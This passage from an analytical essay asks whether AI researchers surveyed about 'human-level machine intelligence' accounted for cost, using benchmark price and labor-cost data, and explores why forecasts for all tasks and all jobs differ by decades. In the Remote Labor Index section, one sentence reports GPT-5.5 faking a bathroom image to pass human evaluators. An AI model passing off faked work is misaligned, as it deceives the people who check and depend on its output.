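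The questionnaire offers another source of evidence. In 2016, about a tenth of respondents saw an optional box inviting comments on how they interpreted the HLMI question. Another tenth saw a box asking which considerations had been important in their answers. The HLMI question received 259 responses that year, so each box would have reached about 26 people, some of whom will have left it blank. The later surveys also put open questions to a random subset of respondents. If the share was still a tenth in 2023, the same box would have reached about 170 people.

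After reading some of these comments, AI Impacts noticed that a number of people who answered its extinction questions had in mind outcomes other than literal extinction. But neither the preprint nor the journal paper reports a comment about the cost of HLMI. Grace and colleagues have made the anonymised data from the 2022 and 2023 surveys public on the Open Science Framework, a research repository.

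A count of comments that mention price would be useful, but it would be better evidence that some respondents considered price than that others ignored it. A respondent who wrote "I assumed hardware would stay expensive" clearly took the clause into account, whereas one who wrote only about robotics might have considered price and had nothing to say about it. The box about important considerations is probably the better place to look, because respondents use it to explain what influenced their dates.

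The 2016 software also recorded when each person first clicked on the HLMI page and when they submitted it. The 43-word definition takes about ten seconds to read at an ordinary speed. Researchers could therefore use the timings to identify people who answered too fast to have read the definition, but not those who read it and then forgot about price.

### Dates for questions without a price

Some of the survey's other questions are about ability and set no limit on cost. If respondents treated HLMI as a stricter milestone than the ones in those questions, its forecast date should be later, but in one case it is earlier.

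The 2023 survey asked when an AI system, given a list of long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics, could solve one "without more input from humans". Its main example was the Millennium Prize problems, seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. Respondents gave this a 50% chance within 27 years, but they gave HLMI a 50% chance within 24. Together, these answers imply that they expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people three years before a leading lab could solve one of these problems at any price.

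If HLMI covers solving such a problem, that order is impossible. It would be impossible even without the definition's cost clause, so the result is not evidence about price in particular. It does suggest that people who gave a date for "every task" hadn't gone through the hardest tasks they could think of. Someone who didn't check whether machines could do those tasks is unlikely to have worked out what doing them would cost.

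Heninger, who points out the oddity, adds two caveats. First, each respondent got only four of the 39 narrow tasks, so most people who estimated a date for HLMI never saw the mathematics question, and perhaps no individual contradicted themselves. Second, nobody knew whether humans could solve these problems, a point Heninger credits to Dávid Matolcsi. HLMI requires machines to outdo human workers, so machines might reach it without solving a problem that no human could ever solve. The three-year difference is also small compared with the 17-year gap between the two ways of asking about HLMI, and about 250 people answered each task question.

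In November 2026, three years after the survey, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize problems. Alpöge found it with the company's AI model Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, published that month in the newsletter Understanding AI. Alpöge describes guiding the approach, so the proof may not meet the survey's condition of no further human input. If it does, AI solved a Millennium Prize problem before reaching HLMI, whereas the combined forecasts put HLMI first.

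Another comparison uses progress in the respondents' own fields. Respondents reported how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level ability it had covered in that time. Grace and colleagues then extended each person's rate of progress in a straight line. If a field had covered a quarter of the distance in five years, for example, the whole distance would take twenty. The median projection reached human level in 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI. The 2016 wording defined human level as software having "roughly human level abilities at the tasks studied in this area", without mentioning cost.

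The two figures are close, as one would expect if respondents had ignored price, but this is weak support for that reading. Even ignoring cost, HLMI should come later than human-level ability in a typical field, because it covers every task and requires machines to be better than people, not roughly as good. A gap of only five years is surprisingly small on any careful reading of the definition. Grace and colleagues warn that no particular share of fields has to reach human level before AI as a whole does. They add that most respondents thought progress in their field had sped up, which would make the straight-line projections too long.

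### How summaries describe HLMI

People who write about the survey, including those who designed it, often leave out the cost condition. In the 2025 paper, Grace and colleagues omit it from the abstract, introduce the HLMI and FAOL questions as asking when AI systems would "outperform humans across all activities", and label HLMI "all human tasks" in their charts. These omissions suggest that even people who know the definition well tend to think of HLMI mainly in terms of ability. Leaving the condition out of a summary doesn't prove that the writer overlooked it, since the team included it deliberately and gives the full definition soon after introducing the questions.

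Other writers have changed more of the definition than the cost condition. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) summarise HLMI as "machines outperforming humans at every task". In their chapter on definitions, they describe it as the ability to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", wording they correctly attribute to Müller and Bostrom's older survey. But in the next chapter, they use the same wording for the question that researchers answered in 2023.

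The substitution makes the milestone much easier. It replaces "every task" with "most human professions" and "better" with "at least as well as a typical human", and it drops the cost condition. A policymaker who relied on that passage would think AI researchers gave a 50% chance by 2047 to something considerably less demanding than the survey's milestone. The review also describes FAOL as requiring "economic deployment", although the survey's instructions were to think about feasibility, not adoption.

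Language models drafted most of the review, and each of its four human authors then checked every reference, but the wrong wording remained. ESPAI respondents had the right definition on the screen in front of them, so it would be unfair to conclude that they did no better. But the case shows how easily someone who knows the subject can substitute one definition of human-level AI for another, and a respondent who already favours another definition could do the same.

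Heninger is more careful. The post quotes both ESPAI definitions in full and describes a world of fully automatable jobs as one in which machines could do anything "better and cheaper" than people. But it too opens by saying that the surveys asked when AI capabilities will exceed human capabilities. It seems to take deliberate effort to keep the words about cost, and Heninger makes that effort because the post is about the exact wording.

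Respondents can also see summaries like these before they take the survey. Many researchers have taken it more than once, and its results have had wide publicity. The invitation to the 2023 survey linked to the abstract of the first survey's paper. Probably few people followed the link, but those who did would have read a description of HLMI that leaves out cost a few minutes before they saw the definition that includes it.

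## Third reading: cost will soon follow ability

A respondent can take the cost clause into account and still give the date they would have given for ability alone, if they believe that a machine's work becomes cheap soon after the machine learns to do it. A delay of a year or two would be too small to notice in a forecast that looks decades ahead, so the answers would not show that respondents had considered cost.

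The survey's dates therefore can't show how many respondents reasoned this way. It is easier to check whether the reasoning is sound, because several research groups have compared the costs of AI and human work since 2025. These comparisons can't show how many respondents held the belief either, because respondents had none of these measurements when they answered.

### A formula for the delay

Suppose that AI first does a task better than people at r times the human cost, and that its cost then falls at a continuous rate g a year. After t years the machine costs r · e^(−gt) times as much as the person. The two costs are equal when

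t = ln(r) / g.

Suppose a machine starts out eight times too expensive for a task. If its cost halves every year, as the cost of software might, g is ln(2), or about 0.69, and the delay is 2.08 / 0.69 = 3 years. If its cost falls by only 10% a year, as the cost of robot hardware might, g is about 0.105 and the delay is about 20 years.

The rate at which the cost falls matters more than the starting cost, because the formula uses the logarithm of r. A machine that starts out 80 times too expensive instead of eight needs only about three more years if its cost halves annually, but 22 more if its cost falls by 10% a year. If human pay also grew by 2% a year after inflation, the robot's 20 years would shrink to about 17.

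When r is below 1, the machine was already cheaper than people before it became better than them, so price causes no delay. As with the robot electrician, a long delay on one task postpones HLMI only if it lasts beyond the year in which machines become better than people at every task.

### How fast AI prices have fallen

Epoch AI took the best models' results on six benchmarks over three years and measured how quickly the price of matching each result fell. The price of matching GPT-4's performance on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold per year. Across all the results, the annual decline ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold. The steepest declines were the most recent, so it is less certain that they will last.

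Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found a slower decline, with prices halving every 1.10 years for economy models and 1.55 years for mid-tier models. Du's figures describe classes of models on the market, whereas Epoch AI's hold performance constant, which is closer to what the formula requires. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, also found that the price of a given benchmark score has fallen remarkably fast.

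These figures leave out much of what a job costs. Epoch AI counts the price per token (a word or piece of a word), so a model with a lower price looks cheaper than it is if it needs more tokens for the same answer. Another measure, the cost of a pass, is the expected cost of getting one correct answer, including failed attempts. *The Price of Progress* cites estimates that this cost fell 24.5-fold per year on one set of mathematics problems and 3.23-fold on a harder one. None of these measures includes the time a person spends checking the answers.

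| Measure | Rate of decline | Delay if r = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, GPT-4's level on science questions | 40-fold per year | 0.6 years |
| Epoch AI, slowest decline | 9-fold per year | 0.9 years |
| Cost of a pass, harder mathematics | 3.23-fold per year | 1.8 years |
| Du, economy models | halves every 1.10 years | 3.3 years |
| Du, mid-tier models | halves every 1.55 years | 4.7 years |

Even the longest of these delays is much shorter than the 17-year framing effect. For work that consists of running a model, a respondent in 2023 could reasonably have thought about price and decided to ignore it.

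However, new abilities can be expensive at first even while the price of old ones falls. Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the recent progress on advanced benchmarks required more expensive models. So the starting ratio r could be high, and even growing, while g also stays high.

### What office work costs

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compared AI models with experienced professionals in 44 mostly digital occupations. The professionals supplied tasks based on their own work, and other experts judged the results without being told which came from people and which from models. On the 220 tasks that the team at OpenAI analysed for cost, a professional needed an average of 404 minutes per task, worth $361 at median wages. The computing for GPT-5 cost about 76 cents per task, or 1/474 as much.

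That comparison ignores quality, and experts judged GPT-5's work better than the professional's only 39% of the time. The team therefore also calculated the cost of a more realistic procedure. An expert tries the model once, spends an average of 109 minutes (worth $86) reviewing the result, and does the task personally if the result isn't good enough. The expected cost is

$0.76 + $86 + 0.61 × $361 ≈ $307,

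which is only 15% less than having the expert do everything. In a second version, the expert keeps asking the model until it produces something acceptable. The last three columns of the table give the professional's cost divided by the cost with the model, so a figure below 1 means that using the model costs more.

| Model | Judged better than the professional | Computing bill only | One try, then redo | Repeated tries |
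|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 5,172 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1,265 | 1.06 | 1.22 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 480 | 1.13 | 1.47 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 474 | 1.18 | 1.63 |

The cost of using these models depends mainly on their ability. GPT-4o had the lowest computing bill but was the most expensive to use. Nearly all the cost of an attempt is the reviewer's time, so the saving from GPT-5 would hardly have changed if the model had been free. To save money on a single try, a model has to produce better work than the professional about 24% of the time (the $87 cost of an attempt divided by $361).

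This favours the third reading. The definition requires unaided machines that are better than people, and such machines should need no more checking than people do. Once a model met that standard on these tasks, the cost of using it would be close to its computing bill. That bill rises with ability. GPT-5's was about 11 times GPT-4o's, and its success rate was three times as high. But even after another elevenfold increase, the model would be more than 40 times cheaper than the professional.

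The accounting omits costs on both sides. It leaves out reviewing the professional's work, which employers often do, and redoing it when it is poor. It also excludes the damage from serious mistakes, although experts rated roughly 3% of GPT-5's failures as catastrophic, a category that includes wrong diagnoses and advice to commit fraud. It does not count the time someone spends explaining the task, either. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse, partly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

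### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 240 projects in fields including architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. Most were bought from freelancers who had already done them for clients. The human versions cost $632.60 on average, with a median of $200. An AI attempt cost $2.34 on average and never more than $30, but the best agent produced acceptable work on only 2.5% of the projects.

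The team also calculated how much a client could save on the whole set by using AI wherever it did acceptable work more cheaply. They treated a failed attempt as infinitely expensive, so the client pays the freelancer instead. The saving was close to zero. Price was clearly not the obstacle, since an average AI attempt cost less than half a percent of the average human fee.

This calculation makes AI look slightly cheaper than it is, because it assumes the client doesn't pay for failed attempts. It also omits the cost of evaluators, who took 11.4 minutes on average to judge a result, and three evaluations decided each case. Those costs would matter to a real client, but they come from work that fails or might fail, as in *GDPval*.

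The best success rate has since risen to 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved it with a budget of up to $150 per project, three times the limit for the other new models. A second AI agent criticised each piece of work, and the first revised it until the second approved it or the budget ran out. If Fable 5 had spent the full $150 on every project, each acceptable result would have cost about $950, more than the average freelancer charged. The true figure is lower, because the researchers set the limit so that most projects wouldn't reach it.

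So the most an agent could spend on a project rose fivefold in less than a year, while the price of a given level of performance was probably falling. This is the best evidence in these benchmarks against the third reading. But $150 is still less than the median human fee, so an agent that succeeded nearly every time at that price would be cheaper than people on more than half the projects. On the smallest projects, it might not be cheaper until prices fell.

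Checking the work may stay expensive for longer. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and calibrated it on older models, but the judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while human evaluators accepted 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, and evaluators could only detect this by opening the 3D model.

Both benchmarks also consist of predefined tasks. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, argue that high scores would not mean that AI could automate whole digital professions. The measurements therefore provide little information about the cost of finding out what a client wants or coordinating with colleagues over several months. An agent might need far more computing for such work than for writing a single report.

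### Agents that work for hours

The main evidence that price could hold back AI on long computer-based work comes from Ord, who estimated that GPT-5 cost about as much as a software engineer on two-hour tasks. Ord used data from METR, an organisation that measures the length of the tasks AI agents can complete. Ord notes that over seven years the largest models grew about 4,000-fold and the tokens they generated per task grew about 100,000-fold. Efficiency also improved greatly, but the cost of the best performance may still have risen exponentially. That would be harmless if the tasks agents can complete grew longer at the same rate, because the cost per hour of human work replaced would stay the same.

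Ord's method probably overestimates the hourly cost. It divides the budget an agent needs to reach its best score by the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, but part of that budget is spent on the longest tasks the agent can manage, which exceed that length. Pricing METR's public data run by run gives a much lower figure. GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29. For frontier models working near the limit of their ability, successful runs cost roughly 3% of the human price, with no upward trend from older models to newer ones. These figures cover computing but not supervision, and agents may succeed mostly on tasks that happen to be cheap. Including failed runs raises the cost for some models that reason at length, but it remains well below the cost of a person.

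Failures could still become very expensive on longer tasks. Stakenborg (2026), in *Agent Economics*, argues that an agent's cost per success rises exponentially with the length of the task, while a person's rises only in proportion to it. A simple version of the argument starts with an agent that has a 50% chance of finishing a task of h hours without a fatal error. Its chance of finishing a task of L hours is then 2^(−L/h), so it needs 2^(L/h) attempts on average. If it costs a dollars per hour of work and a person costs w, they cost the same per success when

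L = h · log₂(w/a).

With invented figures of h = 2 hours, w = $120 and a = $7.50, the agent is cheaper on tasks of up to eight hours. Halving its price raises that limit to ten hours, but doubling its reliable working time to four hours raises it to 16. Price cuts alone therefore raise the limit only a little, contrary to the assumption behind the third reading.

In this example, though, the agent fails 15 out of 16 attempts at an eight-hour task, so it is not better than an engineer who usually succeeds. It therefore fails the definition's ability condition. Once it is reliable enough to meet that condition, most of the cost of retrying disappears. The link between task length and failure may also hold only for some kinds of work. On the Remote Labor Index, the success rate was no lower on tasks that took humans longer.

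*Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents Than It'd Cost Them* (Landymore, 2026) describes users with monthly bills above $150,000 and a Stockholm software engineer who "probably" spends more than a salary on Claude. Like the Nvidia team's computing costs, these figures are totals, so they don't show what each completed task cost.

Computing power could become scarcer too, as Dwarkesh Patel has argued. If chip rents rose faster than models became more efficient, g would be negative, and the formula would give no date for parity until prices began to fall again.

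### Physical work

Robots provide much stronger evidence that the cost clause matters. According to Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026), existing robots can perform three-quarters of the physical tasks in American jobs, which take up 34% of working hours, but they are cost-competitive for only 0.3% of job tasks. If robot prices keep falling as they have, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%.

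Forty years from the study's publication is 2066, well after the survey's 2047 date for HLMI, and 10% is far short of every task. The delays also imply that machines start out much more expensive than people. If a machine's cost falls 10% a year, as in the earlier example, and takes 40 years to match a person's price, it starts at nearly 70 times that price.

The three-quarters figure overstates how much work already meets the survey's ability condition, because robots can do most of those tasks only in limited settings. A robot that can carry boxes only in a carefully arranged warehouse is not better than a worker who can carry them anywhere. Some tasks therefore meet neither the ability condition nor the cost condition. But Anthropic treats price and capability as separate barriers, and on this evidence the price barrier is very large.

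In a comment on Jeffrey Heninger's post about HLMI and FAOL, the economist Jakub Growiec wrote that he expected full automation to come only slightly after HLMI. He attributed some of the lag to AI agents or robot actuators (the parts that make a robot move) being too expensive at first. Under the literal definitions, cost can't explain a lag, because HLMI already requires machines to be cheap. Growiec seems to have thought of HLMI as a milestone of ability, with the cost problem still to be solved afterward.

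Computer vision provides an older precedent. In 2024, Svanberg, Thompson and colleagues at MIT estimated that automation would save American firms money on tasks accounting for only 23% of the wages they paid for visual work that AI could do. A system for one workplace often had too little work to repay its upfront cost. General-purpose models have probably reduced that problem, since the same model can inspect bread and read invoices. Neil Thompson, interviewed in Lorica's *AI Is Coming for Tasks Before It Comes for Jobs* (2026), still thinks that the fixed costs of putting AI to use favour large firms. How many of these costs count in judging whether HLMI has arrived depends on what "cheaply" includes.

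However, past robot prices may be a poor guide to the distant future. Manufacturers have mostly built robots for narrow jobs, and a general-purpose robot could sell in far larger numbers. Prices could also fall faster near HLMI, because machines that are better than people at every task will be better at designing robots and running the factories that make them. A respondent who had this in mind could reasonably expect robot prices to fall much faster than 10% a year. Materials, energy and the time needed to build factories would still limit the decline, and nobody has measured how fast it could be.

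### Which tasks could delay HLMI

The cost requirement is unlikely to delay the milestone for ordinary computer work. The models tested in *GDPval* usually did worse work than professionals, but their computing costs were already hundreds or thousands of times lower than a professional's pay, so price was the easier condition to meet. This is less certain for long projects and problems that need very heavy reasoning. Machines may cost more than people when they first master some of these tasks, but if AI prices keep falling as fast as they have, the delay would probably be a few years.

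For physical work, low wages lengthen the delay between machines doing a job better and doing it more cheaply. If a robot cost $40 an hour when it first cleaned better than people, and its cost then fell by 10% a year, a cleaner on $15 an hour would remain cheaper for another nine years. The cost condition is therefore most likely to delay the milestone for badly paid manual work, especially in homes and other places that vary too much for a simple machine to handle.

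The date when machines learn the work also matters. Anthropic finds that robots can already do much of the work in driving and warehouse jobs, so the prices of those robots have decades to fall before 2047. Robots can do little of the work in nursing or general repair, even in highly controlled surroundings. If robots became better than people at general repair only in 2045, were eight times too expensive at that point, and then fell in price by 10% a year, HLMI would be delayed until about 2065. A respondent who expected this would have had to give a much later date than for ability alone, but one who took "every task" to mean work done on a computer would have had little reason to add time for price.

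## Why forecasts for all tasks and for all jobs differ by about 70 years

The 2023 forecast gives a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation of labor (FAOL) by 2116. Both definitions contain the cost clause. If respondents applied it to both questions, it delayed both dates. If they ignored price in both, or expected machines to become cheap soon after they became able, the dates should be close together. So none of these three readings explains the gap if respondents read both questions the same way. Cost can be part of the explanation only if they gave it more weight when thinking about jobs than about tasks.

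The gap also runs in the wrong direction. Since Katja Grace meant "task" to cover whole occupations, "every task" includes every job, and machines can't reach HLMI before FAOL. For any year t,

P(HLMI by t) ≤ P(FAOL by t).

Respondents have broken this rule by a wide margin since the first survey. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the median answers to each question, before any curve fitting. The two columns show the answers from the half of the sample given fixed probabilities and the half given fixed years.

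| Milestone (2016 survey) | Years until an even chance | Chance within 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10 | 95% |
| Retail salesperson | 13.5 | 91.5% |
| Surgeon | 30 | 50% |
| HLMI | 40 | 30% (within 40 years) |
| AI researcher | 50 | 10% |
| FAOL | 90 | 3% |
| Last occupation to be automated, chosen by the respondent | 100 | 3.5% |

The median estimate was a 10% chance that machines could do all tasks (HLMI) within 20 years, and a 0.01% chance that they could do all jobs (FAOL) by then. Respondents also expected machines to be able to do every task ten years before they could do the single job of AI researcher.

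The 2023 answers show the same pattern. In Adamczewski's tabulation of the raw data, the median respondent who named years directly expected an even chance of HLMI after 20 years and of FAOL after 70. Among people who received fixed years, the median chance was 50% for HLMI within 40 years and 10% for FAOL within 50. The gap therefore exists in the raw answers, although curve fitting probably widens it. Nobody in the fixed-years group gave a probability for anything beyond 50 years, so their FAOL curves have to extend far past that point to reach 50%. When Adamczewski recalculated the forecasts with the original method, FAOL reached 20% in 2051, 50% in 2110 (slightly earlier than the published 2116) and 80% in 2843, a date that comes mostly from the shape of the curve. The figure of about 70 years is therefore uncertain, but the median answers from respondents who named years were still 50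 years apart.

Grace and colleagues wrote in their 2024 preprint that they did not know the reason for the gap, but they offered four possible explanations. Respondents might expect a disruption to science, or thinking through particular jobs might have changed their expectations. The other two explanations, which concerned physical work and adoption, came from the team's testing of the survey questions. In the 2025 journal paper, Grace and colleagues still say they don't know the reason. They keep the first two explanations and add that people may see tasks and occupations as less closely connected than the team does. The explanations about physical work and adoption no longer appear in the main text or the appendices, and the team doesn't say why. They may have come to doubt these explanations, or they may just have shortened the passage.

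### Expecting a disaster

Only the HLMI question rules out a major disruption to science. People who answered the FAOL question could allow for one, which would make their forecast dates later.

The disaster would have to be very likely, though. Suppose that HLMI and FAOL are the same event, and that q is the chance of a disruption large enough to prevent it for 50 years. On the 2016 medians,

(1 − q) × 30% ≤ 3%, so q ≥ 90%.

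This figure is only rough because medians from different groups don't combine exactly. But the people who answered about FAOL also answered about retail salespeople, again without being told to rule out disruption. Their median chance for that job was 60% within 20 years and 91.5% within 50. Anyone who thought a disaster was 90% likely to stop AI research would be unlikely to give such high chances for retail salespeople. Jeffrey Heninger, whose analysis of the gap is the most detailed so far, adds that even COVID did not set AI back by decades.

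### Reading adoption into "full automation of labor"

"Full automation of labor" sounds like it describes an economy in which nobody works any more. A respondent who read it that way would add time for laws to change and for employers to replace their staff. They would probably also think about price, since employers compare the cost of a machine with a wage.

Heninger notes that, on this explanation, respondents expect more than 50 years in which machines could do any job better and more cheaply but people still hold jobs. The economist Jakub Growiec thinks competition would make such a period short. A firm that automated everything except its chief executive would have to wait for that person to make decisions, and it could lose its market to a rival that had automated the chief executive too. Respondents may not have agreed with Growiec, and many people expect the law to protect some jobs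 for a long time.

In the 2022 questionnaire, AI Impacts told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption" at the start of the questions about jobs. It repeated the instruction just before the question about FAOL, when it asked them to name a job that would be among the last to become automatable. People in the HLMI group saw the instruction only once before they gave their dates.

The 2016 answers are stronger evidence against this explanation. The phrase "full automation of labor" appears only at the end of the questions about jobs. If it had made respondents think of adoption, they should have given FAOL a later date than the one they had just given for the last occupation to become automatable. But the median was 90 years for FAOL and 100 for the last occupation, so respondents were already giving very late dates before they reached the phrase. (Some must also have answered inconsistently,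 since all jobs can't become automatable before one of them does.) Respondents may have been thinking of adoption from the first job onwards, but then ten years for truck drivers would be remarkably fast.

### Physical work

The suggestion about physical work matters most for the cost clause, because robots are the machines whose price is most likely to cause a long delay. Suppose the HLMI group imagined work at a computer while the FAOL group imagined plumbers and nurses. The HLMI date would then cover only work that machines can soon do cheaply, and the FAOL date would include the wait for affordable robots. The wording could have encouraged this, because "intelligence" suggests thinking and the list of occupations begins with a truck driver and a surgeon.

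But when respondents were asked to name a job that would be among the last to be automated, they mostly didn't choose manual work. In the 2023 survey, according to Grace and colleagues, the most common answers were in computing and mathematics (91), followed by science (77), healthcare practitioners (56), management (49), and arts, entertainment and media (39). Healthcare and laboratory science both involve skilled manual work, but none of the five largest groups covers construction, cleaning or repair. AI researchers may overrate the difficulty of their own work, or may think first of the jobs they know. Either way, their late dates for FAOL don't seem to come mainly from doubts about what robots will be able to do.

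ChatGPT appeared between the 2022 and 2023 surveys and showed what AI could do with language and code, but not what robots could do with their hands. Grace and colleagues compared the two years' answers from respondents given fixed probabilities, leaving out the most extreme answers. The average date for FAOL came forward by 38 years, the date for the last occupation by 32 and the date for AI researchers by 22. The date for surgeons came forward by only six years and the date for retail salespeople by three, while the date for truck drivers hardly moved. So the FAOL date moved more like the dates for intellectual jobs. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a forecast of a century can shorten by more years than a forecast of ten years, and the confidence interval for the FAOL change runs from 13 to 62 years. Still, if respondents had been waiting mainly for cheap and dexterous robots,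 a year of progress in chatbots should not have changed their forecasts so much.

### What counts as a task

Heninger's best guess is that the gap has to do with what people imagine a "task" to be. For example, translating a contract is a task with a clear beginning and end, but a translator also has to find clients, ask what an ambiguous clause was meant to achieve, and notice when someone has sent the wrong contract. A respondent might expect machines to do anything that can be specified in instructions long before they can take over a whole job. AI researchers may be especially likely to think this way, since a "task" in machine learning is usually a defined problem with a dataset and a score.

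The survey covers AI research both as a task and as a job, so the two kinds of forecast can be compared within one field. In 2023, respondents gave a 50% chance that within 19 years a leading lab could build a system that carries out a machine-learning study from a one-sentence description and writes a paper fit for a leading conference. For replicating a published study, the forecast was 12 years. The forecast for the job of AI researcher was later than those for HLMI (24 years) and for solving a famous open problem in mathematics (27 years), which puts it more than eight years after the forecast for producing a conference paper.

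Physical work can't explain much of that gap, since AI researchers do most of their work on computers. The cost condition, which applies to the job but not to the paper-writing task, is unlikely to explain it either, because AI researchers are expensive to employ and an experiment uses the same computing power whether a person or a machine designs it.

The straight-line projections from respondents' own fields also fit this explanation, because they came from a question about "the tasks studied in this area". Their median was 19 years, close to the 24 years from the other question worded in terms of tasks, while the question about occupations gave 93.

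None of this is direct evidence of what respondents pictured, and Grace clearly intended something broader. But if many respondents thought of short, well-specified tasks, they had less reason to worry about cost, because AI's price advantage over people is greatest on that kind of work. They could have taken the cost clause seriously and still given an early date.

### The questions that came first

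AI Impacts concluded in 2016 that asking about specific jobs "massively changes" the forecasts. Just before the FAOL question, respondents choose a job that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just said that job will take a hundred years can't consistently say that all jobs will be automatable in forty. Respondents in the HLMI group aren't asked to think of the hardest task. They may base their answer on more typical tasks, which would explain how their combined forecast could have AI doing "every task" before it solves a famous mathematical problem.

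This probably explains much of the gap. The 2016 medians for FAOL and the last occupation are close together, and both dates moved more than 30 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. It can't explain the whole gap, because respondents already gave AI researchers a later date than HLMI, and that job is on the list they see before they are asked to think of a last occupation. It is also unclear which group's answer deserves more trust. A forecast about all jobs ought to take the hardest ones into account, but someone who has just thought about the most difficult job imaginable may become too pessimistic.

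Heninger also considers whether the HLMI group gave early dates because they first saw four of the survey's narrow tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, and took these as typical of "all tasks". This could not have happened in 2022, when HLMI was on the first of the questionnaire's seven pages and the narrow tasks were on the fifth. The gap that year was still 104 years, the largest of the three surveys. HLMI came first in 2016 too. For the 2023 survey, the team changed the order and flow of the questions, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), so the sample tasks could have had some influence that year.

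### Does "labor" make people think of wages?

The wording alone might also have led the FAOL group to give price more weight. "Labor" and a list of occupations bring wages to mind, unlike "intelligence". The FAOL group also reads "more cheaply" twice before giving the final date. If they compared machines with wages while the HLMI group thought only about ability, part of the gap would be the time machines need to become cheaper than workers.

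This is a hypothesis, and neither Grace and colleagues nor Heninger includes it among their explanations. Growiec's comment that AI agents and robots may be too expensive at first comes closest, but it is about what will happen, not how respondents read the questions.

For cost alone to explain the gap, machines would have to remain more expensive than people for decades after they could do the work. If the cost of a machine's work fell by 10% a year, a delay of 50 years would mean that it started at about 190 times the cost of a person's work, and a delay of 69 years would mean about 1,400 times. For software whose cost halved every year, a 50-year delay would require a starting cost about a quadrillion times that of a person's work. Some robots may start out 190 times as expensive as people, but it is hard to believe that respondents imagined anything like this for the jobs of AI researchers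 or managers.

The order of the occupations is also the reverse of what one would expect if the dates depended on price. A machine that costs $40 an hour is cheaper than a surgeon but more expensive than most shop assistants. But respondents in 2016 expected shop assistants to become automatable after 13.5 years, surgeons after 30 and AI researchers after 50. They seem to have ranked the jobs by how hard they are for a machine. They may also have considered price and decided that it would cause little delay, which is the third reading. Still, price is unlikely to be the main reason the FAOL date is so late, so the gap is poor evidence that respondents took the cost clause into account.

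### Adamczewski's single forecast

Adamczewski treats the two questions as two ways of asking the same thing and combines the answers into one forecast. The combined forecast gives a 20% chance that machines could do all tasks or occupations by 2048, a 50% chance by 2073 and an 80% chance by 2103.

To produce this forecast, Adamczewski first replaces the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass through all three of a respondent's points. Adamczewski then pools the two sets of answers, resampling the FAOL answers to give both questions equal weight, because more than twice as many people answered about HLMI. The forecast for each year is the median of everyone's probabilities instead of the mean, so it reaches 50% in the year when half the pooled probabilities are at least 50%. This could happen, for example, when 70% of the HLMI answers and 30% of the FAOL answers have reached that level.

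Adamczewski is moderately confident that pooling is an improvement but has very little confidence that the median is better than the mean. The flexible curves hardly change the result. Equal weighting makes the date later, because HLMI answers would otherwise make up about 69% of the pool.

The practical argument for pooling is that people will remember one date whatever the researchers publish, and at present that date is nearly always the one for HLMI. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that gave a date for either milestone. Six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both. AI Impacts also left FAOL out of its headline forecast in 2022, although it called the two milestones "conceptually similar".

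One objection to pooling is that it averages over different readings. If one group answered about well-specified tasks and the other about whole careers, 2073 is not a forecast of either. Adamczewski replies that Grace and colleagues already combine answers from people who were given fixed years with answers from people who were given fixed probabilities, and that anyone who rejects pooling on principle should reject that too. This is only partly convincing, because the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities groups saw the same definition and so were clearly forecasting the same event, while it is disputed whether the tasks and occupations groups were. Pooling also can't show how much weight people gave to cost, because both definitions include the cost clause.

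Adamczewski advises against quoting a single year and suggests saying that experts think full automation is unlikely (20%) to be feasible by 2048 but will probably (80%) be feasible by 2103. Even that leaves out much of the disagreement, since the middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for 2048.

For 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one large cluster of individual FAOL probabilities near zero and another near 100%, while the HLMI answers never split so sharply. Perhaps some people read FAOL much as others read HLMI, and the rest had a far more demanding milestone in mind. Growiec suspects that some respondents put the date far in the future because automating every job would mean handing over political and managerial decisions too, which they don't want to accept. But the split could also come from the two ways of asking, since people asked about fixed years gave much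 lower probabilities. Analyzing the answers to each question format separately would show whether the clusters remain.

### Tests that the existing data allow

Anyone can run that test, because the anonymised answers are public. Heninger also proposes testing whether people who received difficult sample tasks gave later dates for HLMI. The software assigns the tasks at random, so a clear difference would be good evidence that the examples changed what people understood by "every task". The 2022 data could serve as a control, because the tasks came after the HLMI question that year and so shouldn't have affected the answers. Nobody appears to have published the result of such a test.

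The answers about which occupation would be automated last would help test the explanations based on physical work and price. If concerns about robots made the FAOL date late, people who named a manual job should have given later dates than people who named a desk job. If wages mattered, people who named a badly paid job should have given later dates. Respondents chose these jobs themselves, so a difference could also reflect their other opinions, but finding no difference would make both explanations less likely. The questionnaire had comment boxes after both the FAOL and HLMI questions, so a researcher could also compare how often each group mentioned robots, employers or cost.

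Heninger also suggests asking some people both questions, to see whether the same person would still put the dates decades apart. A new survey could test the idea about wages directly by removing "and more cheaply" from both definitions for a random half of each group. If this moved the FAOL date earlier by much more than the HLMI date, cost would have mattered more to people thinking about jobs than to people thinking about tasks.

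## Surveys that left the cost clause out

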